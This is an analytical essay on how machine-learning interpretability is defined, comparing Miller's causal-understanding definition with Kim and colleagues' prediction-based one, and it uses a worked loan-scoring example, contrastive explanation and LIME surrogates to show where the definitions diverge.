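Miller's survey equates a model's interpretability with "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". A footnote explains that "decision" is meant broadly and covers any output, but Miller does not define "observer". The survey's discussion of explanation involves an explainer and an explainee, but an observer may also understand a decision that nobody has explained. Miller adopts Lipton's view that explanation is post-hoc interpretability, and treats it as one way to reach understanding. Another is to design a system whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place. Miller uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, but distinguishes both from explanation.

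Miller defines interpretability as a degree and notes that people can regard one system as more interpretable than another, but his survey gives no method for measuring this. Anyone who wants to rank two models by his definition first has to devise a test of understanding, whereas Kim and colleagues could compare conditions by accuracy and time.

The June 2017 version calls this "a simple definition" and names no source for it. The final version, from August 2018, credits Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), a survey from the workshop whose reading list Miller's team had scored. However, the definition that Beisbart and Räz quote from Biran and Cotton in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022) is rather different. It calls a system interpretable if a human can understand its "operations", "either through introspection or through a produced explanation".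 It doesn't mention causes or decisions, and it doesn't allow for degrees of interpretability. *Explain To Decide* (2023) says Miller "adapted" Biran and Cotton's definition, which seems fair. Since Miller's wording was already in the June version, without the credit, the emphasis on causes was probably Miller's own.

The two definitions can give different results. A refused applicant who learns only that the missed payments made the difference partly understands the cause of that decision, but does not know the formula and so does not understand the lender's operations. Miller attributes interpretability to a model but asks the observer to understand the cause of a single decision. This fits the survey's focus on what Miller calls everyday explanation, which concerns why particular things happened more than general relationships. Miller justifies this focus by citing earlier findings that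 users lose trust when they cannot understand particular decisions or behaviour.

Other researchers have applied causal explanation to a model's behaviour as a whole. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) follows the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation answers questions about what would have been different. It aims to explain how a model's output varies in general, not why it took one particular value. For the lender, this would mean knowing how any change in income or missed payments would affect the outcome. Miller's definition can be met for a single decision with less knowledge than this.

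### What counts as a cause

Miller reviews several competing philosophical theories of what a cause is. In some, a cause transfers energy to the thing it affects. In others, the effect depends on the cause, for example because the cause makes it more probable. Miller concludes that counterfactuals matter to all of them, because each relies in some way on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People also seem to think about causes this way. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide and judged where one would have gone without the collision. The participants' eyes followed the path that the ball would have taken.

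For AI researchers, Miller recommends a formal account by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It represents a situation as a set of variables, with a function for each variable that depends on others. For the lender, the variables are income, missed payments, score and decision. The score depends on income and missed payments, and the decision depends on the score. Factors outside the model, such as the applicant's job, determine the first two. In Miller's informal version, one or more events are an actual cause of an outcome if they meet three conditions:

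- AC1: the events and the outcome all happened.
- AC2: if the variables in those events had taken some other values, the outcome would not have happened.
- AC3: the set of events is minimal, so it contains nothing irrelevant.

The applicant from earlier sections has an income of 35,000 and two missed payments, scores 7 − 6 = 1 and is refused. Here is how the conditions apply to four possible causes, all of which satisfy AC1.

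| Possible cause | Change that would lead to approval (AC2) | Minimal (AC3) | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | one missed payment: 7 − 3 = 4 | yes | yes |
| Income of 35,000 | income of 50,000: 10 − 6 = 4 | yes | yes |
| Both together | both changes: 10 − 3 = 7 | no, since either is enough | no |
| Address in the north | none | – | no |

By these conditions too, the refusal has at least two causes, although Miller's definition refers to "the cause". The score of 1 is also a cause, one step further along the chain. If we also represent the lender's threshold as a variable, the threshold of 4 is another cause, because the applicant would have passed a threshold of 1. What counts as a cause therefore depends partly on what the modeller allows to vary.

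This account can also give a different answer from feature attribution. A poorer applicant who earns 15,000 and has missed two payments scores 3 − 6 = −3. Without the missed payments the score would be 3, which is still too low, so the missed payments fail AC2. Income passes, because an income of 50,000 would lead to approval. But the attributions measured from zero are +3 for income and −6 for missed payments, which suggests that the missed payments caused the refusal. An applicant who relied on these attributions and paid every bill on time would be refused again.

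The informal version gives the wrong answer when one cause pre-empts another. In an example that Miller repeats, a woman unlocks a car with her key just before her husband presses the remote control. The key unlocked the door, but it fails AC2 because the remote would have unlocked the door anyway. Halpern and Pearl's full definition deals with such cases by letting us hold other variables fixed while we test a possible cause. Under some versions of this definition, the poorer applicant's missed payments would count as a cause after all.

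### Fact and foil

If a decision has several causes, someone explaining it must choose which to mention. Miller thinks the choice depends on the question. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind and want to know why it happened instead of that alternative. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because heat is a reason to do either. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) in calling what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

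A foil is another outcome, such as approval, whereas a counterfactual tests a possible cause, such as the number of missed payments, by changing it.

Miller illustrates the idea with an imaginary system that classifies images of arthropods by these features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
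| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If a user asks why the system labelled an image as a beetle instead of a spider, the system only needs to answer that the animal has six legs. Six legs do not make an animal a beetle, so a full explanation of the label would have to cover the other features too. Peter Lipton argued that contrastive questions are often easier to answer because the answer need only cite a difference between the two cases. If the user had expected a fly, the same answer would be useless, since flies also have six legs. The system should then mention the number of eyes, which is the only difference between a beetle and a fly in this table.

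Approval is the obvious foil for the refused loan, but it doesn't narrow the choice of answers. The lender's model has only two outputs, so asking why it refused instead of approving is the same as asking why it refused, and both income and missed payments remain possible answers. Miller describes a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that includes more useful contrasts, between two objects or between one object at two times. If the applicant asks why a colleague who earns 60,000 and has also missed two payments got a loan, the answer is the colleague's higher income, because their payment records are the same. Now suppose the lender approved this applicant a year ago, when the income was the same but there were no missed payments. If the applicant asks what has changed, the answer is the missed payments. Both answers correctly explain the same refusal by the same model.

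Most of the researchers Miller reviews think every why-question has a foil, even if nobody states it. Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that a good answer then has to trace an unbroken chain of causes. Miller and his co-authors also acknowledge in their workshop paper that a system may not be able to find out which foil a user has in mind. Miller's definition of interpretability doesn't mention foils. But if people understand causes by contrast, an observer may understand why the system chose "beetle" over "spider" but not why it chose "beetle" over "fly".

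### Choosing what to say

Even when the foil is known, there are often several causes to choose from. In Miller's imagined conversation, a user asks why the system labelled an image as a spider and not a beetle. Spiders and beetles differ in their legs, eyes and wings, but the system mentions only the legs. People are used to selecting causes this way, and most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang.

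The psychological research that Miller and colleagues summarise suggests how people select causes. When people imagine how things could have turned out differently, they tend to change events that were unusual, recent or under someone's control. The applicant's missed payments probably fit this description better than the applicant's income does. The lender's threshold is as much a cause as either, but it applies to everyone and never changes, so few people would think to mention it. A system that selected causes as people do could therefore satisfy applicants with its explanations while rarely drawing attention to the lender's own choices, and a regulator might want it to select different causes.

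Miller also regards explanation as social, because the explainer chooses what to say partly based on what the other person seems to know. In the rest of the conversation about the spider, the user asks why the system inferred that the animal has eight legs, and the system highlights the legs it counted. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled as spiders. The user then points out that an octopus can also have eight legs, and the system replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. These answers concern the image, the training data and the purpose of the system, and a user might understand any one of them without the others. "The cause of a decision" could refer to any of the three, and the definition does not specify how far back an observer's understanding must go.

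The 2017 version of the survey listed three main findings: explanations are contrastive, selected and social. The final version added that probabilities usually don't help much in an explanation. People find a statistical generalisation unsatisfying unless they also learn what causes the pattern. For instance, telling the applicant that the lender refuses most people with an income of 35,000 does not explain why it refuses them.

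Miller and colleagues also report that the likelihood that a stated cause is true is not the most important criterion people use when judging explanations. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo found that people disproportionately favour simple explanations over more likely ones. An explanation can therefore satisfy observers and still leave them mistaken about the cause, which is another reason to be careful about using people's preferences to measure interpretability, at least in Miller's sense.

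### Attribution, explanation and justification

Miller calls identifying causes "causal attribution" and treats it as only one part of explanation. An explainer also has to select from those causes and convey the selection, so that the other person has enough information to understand what happened. If the lender printed every step behind a refusal, from the income and missed payments to the score and the threshold, that would be attribution. With a model this small, the printout might also serve as an explanation, and Miller and colleagues accept that some models may be simple enough to make selection unnecessary. But a neural network's printout might run to millions of steps, and a reader would have to find the few that distinguish the fact from the foil.

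Despite its name, feature attribution is not necessarily causal attribution, as the poorer applicant's scores showed.

For Miller, a justification "explains why a decision is good" but need not describe how the system reached it. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) puts this in terms of purposes and mechanisms, and counts a justification as an explanation by purpose. The lender might justify the refusal by pointing out that people who miss payments often fail to repay loans. This would be an equally good reason for refusing the applicant even if the model had ignored missed payments and considered only income. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) notes that even a system that is not interpretable can produce justifications, for example by arguing persuasively that its decision was correct.

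A correct explanation can also show that a decision has no good justification, as when the pneumonia model gave lower risk scores to patients with asthma.

Beisbart and Räz think that people who claim a right to an explanation of a decision that affects them arguably want a justification, although giving the reasons for a decision requires at least some explanation of it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that algorithmic decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified. Miller's definition does not require this, since an applicant can understand why the lender refused the loan and still consider the rule unfair. Miller recognises that someone who builds a system to win users' trust may care more about persuading them that a decision was right than about conveying its true cause. Such persuasion might increase trust, but it would not make the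 system more interpretable by Miller's definition.

### Explanations that are not causal

Philosophers have also described explanations that do not refer to causes. Miller mentions these but excludes them from the survey because, he says, they present different challenges for explainable AI. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, objects that this leaves out part of why algorithms make the decisions they do. A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. Similarly, a program that assigns shifts to nurses may choose one schedule partly because of the mathematics of optimisation.

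Kasirzadeh's main example is Nora, a capable job applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. One could explain the rejection by identifying the features of Nora's application that caused it. One could also ask what the algorithm was trained to optimise, which statistical assumptions it relied on, what was in its training data, and which facts about Nora it could represent as numbers. For example, if replacing employees is expensive, the company may have trained the algorithm to look for people who will stay a long time. Some considerations are hard to represent as numbers. Kasirzadeh describes a judge who dismissed a speeding charge against a 96-year-old man who had been driving his sick son to the doctor. The judge called the driver "a good man", a quality that would be difficult to turn into an input.

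Even the lender's model allows a mathematical explanation. The model doubles an applicant's income in tens of thousands and subtracts for missed payments, so nobody who earns less than 20,000 can reach the score of 4 needed for a loan. This arithmetic explains a whole class of refusals without mentioning what any of these people did. The applicant who earns 15,000 would probably learn more from it than from being told that income was the cause.

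A defender of Miller could reply that many of these explanations are causal. If the company had chosen a different goal for its algorithm, Nora might have got the job, so the choice of goal passes the counterfactual test and is a cause that came before her application. Kasirzadeh similarly notes that the algorithm might have decided differently if its designers had represented the problem in another way.

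The reply works less well for the strawberries. The mother would have succeeded with 24, so having 23 was a cause of her failure. But this doesn't explain why 24 would have been better, and nobody could intervene to make 23 divisible by 3. Kasirzadeh's later paper, *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), acknowledges the view that mathematics merely represents causal relations, but holds that the mathematical fact, not any causal relation, is responsible for the mother's failure.

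Miller only places non-causal explanation outside the survey's scope, so Kasirzadeh's claim that Miller "entirely dismisses" it is too strong. But Miller's definition of interpretability does not include this limit on scope. Someone who quotes the definition alone will count only an observer's understanding of causes as interpretability, even when the most useful thing to understand is a consequence of the formula. Kasirzadeh would reserve full accounts of a decision's mathematics for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether someone gets a job.

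## How prediction came to stand in for cause, 2018 to 2026

Many people who quote Miller's definition seem to have taken it from Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* instead of from Miller's survey. The textbook's chapter *Interpretability* gives Miller's definition first and the prediction definition second, and Molnar reworded both. Later authors have often copied his wording and presented it as Miller's or as Kim and colleagues', and some have confused who defined what.

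### Molnar's two sentences

Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* gives Miller's definition as "the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision". Molnar likes this definition and calls it non-mathematical. Molnar wrote in an earlier version of the chapter that interpretability has no mathematical definition, and later softened this to say that one is difficult to find. The chapter then gives a second definition, "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result", and cites Kim, Khanna and Koyejo. This definition isn't mathematical either, but it is easier to quantify.

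The change to Miller's definition is small. "Observer" became "human", which excludes the possibility that one AI system might be the observer of another.

Molnar's changes to Kim and colleagues' definition matter more. Kim and colleagues had called a method interpretable "if a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar made this a matter of degree, as in Miller's definition, and replaced "method" with "model". Kim and colleagues wrote their definition to test MMD-critic, which summarises data and is not a model in the usual sense, so the new wording arguably no longer covers MMD-critic.

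Molnar also replaced "correctly and efficiently" with "consistently". Molnar presumably means consistently right, though the word alone would also allow consistently wrong predictions. Dropping "efficiently" has larger effects. The original definition could not rank the 2016 pilot's two best conditions, but without the efficiency requirement, prototypes with criticisms rank first. Someone who needed a week with pencil and paper to work out a single output would also count as able to predict it.

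After giving the two definitions, Molnar writes that the more interpretable a model is, the easier it is to comprehend why it made certain decisions. This is much closer to Miller's definition, so Molnar did not choose prediction over cause.

Leanpub, which sells the book, dates the third edition to March 2025. The opening chapters include definitions of interpretability, according to the *Introduction*, but the edition also has a new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, on what people want interpretability for. Molnar writes there that researchers rarely discuss which goals their methods serve, and admits leaving this out of earlier editions. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar calls interpretability "a fuzzy concept" and advises readers to embrace the fuzziness. Molnar also distinguishes models that people can understand entirely from those where they can understand only some parts, or only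 single predictions, and would use "entirely interpretable" only for the simplest models, if at all.

### How the wording travelled

Kim and colleagues presented the prediction definition in December 2016, six months before Miller's survey began to circulate, but readers could easily take it for a later revision of Miller's definition because Molnar gives Miller's first. Both definitions have been available since June 2017, but authors' choice between them has changed, and so has the accuracy of their quotations.

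*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) chooses Miller's definition, which it calls "simple, yet elegant", and keeps the word "observer". It also credits Miller with a sentence very close to one in Molnar's chapter, about when one model is more interpretable than another.

*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) gives both definitions almost exactly in Molnar's wording, as though Miller and Kim had written them that way. In its version of the prediction definition, a human has to predict the model's "decisions" instead of its "result", which brings in a word from Miller's definition. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey for the insurance industry, puts Molnar's version of the prediction definition in quotation marks and introduces it as an alternative to Miller's.

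O'Reilly's *Model Explainability and Interpretability*, a chapter of a book for practitioners, has the most altered version. It quotes Kim and colleagues as defining interpretability as "the degree to which a machine's output can be consistently predicted". This wording no longer mentions a person. One neural network can learn to predict another's outputs quite well, so by this definition the second network would be interpretable even if nobody understood either network.

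Other authors have misattributed definitions. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) quotes the prediction definition accurately in its introduction but credits it to Biran and Cotton and to Miller as well as to Kim and colleagues. Neither Biran and Cotton nor Miller defines interpretability that way. The appendix lists a separate definition for each group and notes that Miller's "emphasises the causal aspect", so the authors knew the difference. But a reader of the introduction alone would conclude that all three agreed.

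A year later, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) merged Kim and colleagues' definition with Miller's in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They write that both sources suggest a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results "and the cause of such results". But Kim and colleagues did not mention causes, and Miller asked observers to understand a cause, not to predict it. The merged definition may well be better than either original.

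The meaning of Lipton's term "simulatability" has changed in the same way. Lipton required a person to work through a model's own calculations. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a model is simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position Concepts* (2025) first says that interpretability requires understanding cause and effect, then explains it as how easily a person can predict a model's output for new inputs "based on previous outputs", which it also calls simulatability. The neighbour with the postcode rule made predictions this way, using 100 past cases and never seeing the lender's formula.

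By 2020, some authors were using both "interpretability" and "simulatability" to mean prediction, but these works are too few to show how common each choice is.

### The definitions part by part

The table sets the original definitions beside the later versions.

| Version | Observer | Ability | Thing grasped | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' original | a user | predict correctly and efficiently | the results | a method |
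| Kim and colleagues' in *Interpretability* | a human | predict consistently | the result | a model |
| Kim and colleagues' in O'Reilly | none | predict consistently | the output | a machine |
| Miller's original | an observer | understand | the cause | a decision |
| Miller's in *Interpretability* | a human | understand | the cause | a decision |
| The merged version in Barbiero and colleagues (2026) | a user | predict correctly and efficiently | the results and their cause | a method |

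The two original definitions differ in every column, but the differences in ability and in the thing grasped matter most. These two can also be separated. For example, an experimenter could ask people to predict what would happen if a cause were absent, which combines Kim and colleagues' ability with something like Miller's thing grasped. Some arguments for prediction support only the ability in Kim and colleagues' definition, and some arguments for cause support only the thing grasped in Miller's.

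### Why choose prediction

The most obvious advantage of prediction is that researchers can score it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* measures how useful explanations are by dividing the prediction accuracy of people who learned about the model with explanations by that of people who learned without them. If people who see only past decisions get 60 percent right and people who also see explanations get 75 percent, the explanations have a usefulness of 75/60 = 1.25.

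A single score can also penalise both accurate explanations that are too complicated to use and simple ones that are inaccurate. Most applicants could not apply the lender's program code if they were given it. If they were told only that "income matters", they could apply that easily but would often be wrong. Applicants would predict decisions badly in both cases, so the researcher would not need separate measures of clarity and accuracy.

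However, a score covers only the cases in the test. Barbiero and colleagues consider pictures made of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, and point out that nobody could check a person's predictions for all 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. (This is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, although they claim it is more.) A billion computers that each checked a billion pictures a second would need about 40,000 years. So a researcher has to choose a sample, and a person can do well on it with a rule that fails on other pictures.

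Researchers can also mark a prediction against the model's output without deciding what a cause is. Everyone agrees that the model refused the applicant who earns 15,000, but whether the missed payments caused the refusal depends, as we saw, on the version of Halpern and Pearl's account. To test whether the applicant understands the cause, a researcher must choose a version before marking the answers.

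Researchers avoid less difficulty than it seems by testing prediction instead of cause. A researcher can ask "Would this person have got the loan without the missed payments?" and check the answer against the lender's formula, without deciding whether to call the missed payments a cause. Questions like this can cover most of what an applicant needs to know about causes.

Finally, a prediction test measures a person's understanding rather than the display's accuracy. Suppose two applicants see the same chart, with +7 for income and −6 for missed payments. One realises that the total has to reach 4, and the other thinks any positive total is enough. The chart is equally accurate for both, but only the first applicant could use it to predict the next decision. This is a good reason to test people, but it doesn't favour prediction over cause, because a researcher could just as well ask both applicants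 what would have changed the outcome.

Another reason engineers like prediction is that they can train models for it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post, describes a method by Mike Wu and colleagues called tree regularisation. During training, a neural network incurs a penalty if only a complicated decision tree could approximate it, with complexity measured as the average number of yes-or-no questions the tree needs to reach an answer. Because the usual training procedure cannot use this measure directly, a second network learns to estimate it. The resulting networks did much better than simple decision trees on the same tasks, but the penalty nearly doubled training time. A person can use the tree to predict roughly what the network will do, but the tree need not match how the network reaches its outputs.

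### What a correct prediction can miss

Applicants who want to contest a loan refusal already know the output, so being able to predict it doesn't help them argue against it. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who needs some justification for why the system made that prediction. Moraffah and colleagues list questions about a credit application, such as whether the applicant's race or gender caused the rejection, and whether the system would have made the same decision if these had been different.

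Suppose one of our applicant's two missed payments is a mistake in the records. The correct score is then 7 − 3 = 4, and the applicant should get the loan. If the applicant knows that missed payments matter, they can find the mistake and ask the lender to correct it. If they instead rely on the neighbour's postcode theory, which correctly predicted the refusal, they will complain about discrimination against the north district. The lender can easily show that it never looks at postcodes, and the applicant will not get the loan.

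A defender of prediction can fairly answer that the neighbour's rule fails on unusual applicants and that a proper test would include them. Someone who can predict the lender's output for every combination of income and missed payments can compare any two of them and see what makes the difference. *New Perspective of Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines "human predictability" in a similar way, as how easily a person can predict the change in a model's output when its input changes. For the lender, this means knowing that one fewer missed payment raises the score by 3. The neighbour would fail a test of this ability. The definition is a compromise because people still have to predict, but what they predict is the effect of a change.

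The compromise covers causes among the inputs, but repair often depends on causes inside the system, and even perfect prediction can mislead people about those. Suppose a software fault makes the lender count every missed payment twice. Someone who earns 35,000 and has missed one payment should score 7 − 3 = 4 and be approved, but the system calculates 7 − 6 = 1 and refuses. An employee who studies the decisions works out that each missed payment lowers the score by 6 points. This rule is correct for every possible applicant and correctly predicts the effect of any change in income or missed payments.

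The employee decides that the penalty is too high and asks an engineer to halve it, from 3 to 1.5. The system now makes the decisions the lender wanted, because it counts each missed payment twice and 2 × 1.5 = 3. Some months later, someone notices the double counting and fixes it. Each missed payment now takes off only 1.5 points, so our original applicant, with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments, scores 7 − 3 = 4 and gets a loan that the lender meant to refuse. The employee could predict everything the system did but was wrong about why, and the error did no harm until someone fixed the double counting.

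Accident investigators are in a similar position, because they already know what the system did. The University of York's *interpretability techniques*, a guide to making machine learning safe, gives the example of a requirement that explanations of single decisions should help to identify the cause of an accident.

A change in conditions can expose the same weakness without any repair. Molnar's *Introduction* tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its foot. When its owner asked for 2 + 5, it tapped seven times. Any spectator who could add would have predicted this correctly and efficiently, and probably would have thought that the horse was adding too. The horse was actually watching the questioner and stopped tapping at tiny changes in their body language. This worked only when the questioner knew the answer, so the spectators' predictions would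 have failed when the questioner didn't.

Molnar mentions a similar classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but relied on snow in the background. This did not lower its score on the test data. A user who thought the classifier relied on the animals would have correctly predicted most of its outputs on that data, but would have been wrong about a dog in the snow.

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that being able to predict a model's output is "essential (but not enough)" for the model to be interpretable. The employee's mistake supports the claim that prediction is not enough. Whether it is essential depends on what one is trying to understand. Someone who cannot predict a model's outputs surely does not understand the whole model. But the applicant who guessed wrongly about a colleague's loan still understood a cause of one refusal, which is enough to meet Miller's definition.

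Gambhir and colleagues define the terms differently, at least for physics. They treat interpretability as a user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and explainability as covering the model's scientific content. They regard the two as independent, so a physicist could have a formula that is easy to compute but reveals nothing about nature. This removes some of the competition between prediction and cause, but only by moving the question of why from interpretability to explainability.

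### Models more able than their observers

In the cases so far, a person could do what the model does, at least when given its formula. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* raises a problem for models that outperform people. A person who can step through a simulatable model's procedure can do the task as well as the model can, so the post argues that a simulatable model must be "at a human-level or lower".

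Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses a move in a game by playing out many possible continuations. A person who could simulate a strong program of this kind could play as well as it does. Nobody can do that during a game, so the program is not simulatable by Lipton's definition. Yet people who know the search procedure understand quite well how the program chooses its moves, and the post describes this mismatch as a fault in the definition. The same argument applies to the prediction definition, since anyone who could quickly predict each of the program's moves could play them.

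The argument is right about people who already have the model, but not about people who don't. A loan officer who judges applicants by instinct may be worse than the lender's formula at predicting who will repay. Once the officer has the formula, they can work through it and do exactly as well. The formula is simulatable, even though it outperformed the officer before they learned it. A model can therefore contain a rule that no human knew and still be simulatable, as long as the rule is short enough for people to use.

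What a person can simulate also depends on time and tools. The post suggests a weaker standard, "theory simulatability", in which a person studies an algorithm for a few hours, then has to run it from memory with a pen, blank paper and as much time as necessary. Tree search passes, though a single move might take a very long time. A large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights. To pass, the person would have to discover a simpler account of how it makes decisions. Gambhir and colleagues similarly compare interpretability with how short a description of the model can be. The rules of tree search fit on a page, unlike the weights of a language model such as Kimi K3.

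Whether the tree search counts depends on the wording of the prediction definition. Kim and colleagues required efficient prediction, which rules it out. Molnar's version sets no time limit and could allow it. Neither version specifies whether the person may use tools. If any tool is allowed, someone with Kimi K3's weights and enough computers can predict its outputs by running another copy, so publishing a model's weights would be enough to make it interpretable. If no tools are allowed, a model that anyone could follow with a pocket calculator might fail. Neither result seems right, so a prediction test has to specify which tools the person may use as well as which cases they must predict.

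In other cases, even experts cannot be expected to predict what a model will produce. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. They could verify it without having predicted it. To predict the proof, someone would have had to find it, which would have settled the conjecture without the model. They might still have guessed that the model would disprove the conjecture, since there were only two possible verdicts.

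On this problem, the mathematicians would have failed to predict the model's output because the mathematics was difficult, and a clear account of how the model worked would hardly have helped them. Their failure would have been a poor measure of how well they could understand the output once they had it, since they could check each step of the proof themselves.

Miller's definition doesn't fit the case well either. The proof shows why the conjecture is false, so it justifies the model's answer in Miller's sense. It doesn't show what in the model's training or calculations led to that proof rather than another, or none. The mathematicians could verify the whole argument without knowing what caused the decision, and neither definition covers their understanding of the output.

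Not every model's output can be checked directly. A reader can check a proof line by line, but when a model refuses a loan, nobody can know at the time whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant and the lender therefore still need to know how the model reached its decision.

People can also predict some things about a model that is more able than they are. A weak chess player cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. A mathematician who cannot anticipate a model's proofs might learn to predict which kinds of problem it will fail on, or whether it will admit that a step is missing. The forum post argues that, for long-term safety, the reasons for particular decisions matter less than whether a system is following "bad cognitive policies", and these broader predictions are closer to that concern. Anyone who uses prediction as a criterion for such models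 has to choose which features of the output people should be able to predict. Requiring an exact match is reasonable when the lender's only outputs are "approve" and "refuse", but not when the output is a new proof.

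## Interpretation and explanation of models already trained, 2017 to 2026

When people can neither read a model nor work through it, they have to rely on an account of it, usually from a post-hoc method. Such an account can be easy to understand but wrong about the model. Several authors have given "interpretation" and "explanation" separate meanings, partly to distinguish how understandable an account is from how accurate it is, but their definitions are incompatible with one another.

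### A surrogate for the refused applicant

Suppose the lender keeps its formula secret but will say what it would decide for any applicant. An outsider wants to know why it refused the applicant with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments, and uses LIME, the surrogate method of Ribeiro and colleagues. LIME randomly generates applicants similar to the real one, collects the model's output for each, and fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to applicants closer to the real one. To keep the arithmetic short, the outsider instead picks nine cases and weights them equally.

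If "approve" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, the linear model that fits best is

surrogate = 0.306 + (income in tens of thousands) ÷ 6 − (missed payments) ÷ 3

The outsider reads 0.5 or more as "approve". The table gives the lender's decision in each case, with the surrogate's value in brackets.

| Income | 1 missed payment | 2 missed payments | 3 missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | refuse (0.39) | refuse (0.06) | refuse (−0.28) |
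| 35,000 | approve (0.56) | refuse (0.22) | refuse (−0.11) |
| 45,000 | approve (0.72) | refuse (0.39) | refuse (0.06) |

The surrogate matches all nine decisions and uses the right inputs, but it weights them incorrectly. An extra 15,000 of income offsets one missed payment in the lender's formula, but it takes 20,000 in the surrogate. Someone who earns 33,000 and has missed one payment gets 0.52 from the surrogate, which means "approve", but the lender calculates 6.6 − 3 = 3.6 and refuses. If our applicant's income rose to 50,000, the surrogate would give 0.47, which means "refuse", but the lender would approve.

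### Which part is the interpretation

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an explanation as the collection of features that contributed to the decision in a given example. The features must belong to a domain people can understand, such as images or text. Income and missed payments qualify, but they would not if the lender called them V1 and V2. By this definition, the surrogate's two weights explain the refusal.

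Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, often a class that the model predicts, to a domain that people can make sense of. Interpreting "refuse" could then mean describing a typical refused applicant, which the surrogate does not do. For neural networks, Montavon and colleagues search for an input that maximizes the network's response for the class. With images, the result is often a mostly grey picture with a few edges. Adding a second model, which represents what natural images look like, makes the picture more realistic. But if the second model has too much influence, the picture reflects that model more than the network and may hide the network's faults.

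Even with this definition, one decision can have several explanations. Montavon and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis, which shows what would make the output higher or lower by squaring the rate at which it changes with each input. For the lender's score, this gives 2² = 4 for income and 3² = 9 for missed payments, whoever the applicant is. They also describe methods that show what makes up the output by dividing it among the inputs. These give our applicant +7 for income and −6 for missed payments. Sensitivity also depends on units. If the lender measured income in thousands, the sensitivity for income would fall from 4 to 0.04, but income's share of the score would still be +7.

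*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions of "interpretation" and "explanation" from 12 sources. Only two of the 12 define both, and one of these pairs closely resembles the other. The table lists Miller's definition under "interpretation" and credits it to Biran and Cotton. It lists a very similar definition under "explanation", about how far a person can understand the reasons behind a decision.

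Their own proposal defines explanation as the process of describing one or more facts in a way that helps people understand something related to them, and interpretation as assigning meaning to the result. In our example, the explanation is inventing the nine applicants and fitting the surrogate, which produces the numbers 1/6 and −1/3. The interpretation is reading −1/3 as "missed payments count against this applicant". NIST, the US standards agency, also connects interpretation with meaning, but with the meaning of a system's output rather than of an explanation's result.

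Palacio and colleagues hold that LIME's weights have no causal interpretation, because LIME relies on unrealistic invented cases and a surrogate that is never quite accurate. This seems right about the weights, since the error enters only when the outsider fits a line to the lender's answers, but too strict about the queries made before that step. When the outsider removes one missed payment and the lender's answer changes to "approve", the outsider has learned a cause of the refusal, at least on the simplest counterfactual test.

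Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2020) that a model's output already has an explanation before anyone fits a surrogate. On one traditional philosophical account, people explain an event by deducing it from a law and some facts. The lender's formula and the applicant's details explain the refusal because together they imply it. If the formula had a billion parameters, the explanation would be harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation. Miller, by contrast, would call it causal attribution rather than explanation if nobody could follow the calculation.

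Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. By this definition, the outsider who replaces the lender's calculation with a surrogate is interpreting, and both the calculation and the surrogate are explanations. They would call this interpretation local, because the surrogate covers only some of the decisions that the calculation explains, and approximative, because the surrogate's outputs are only similar to the calculation's.

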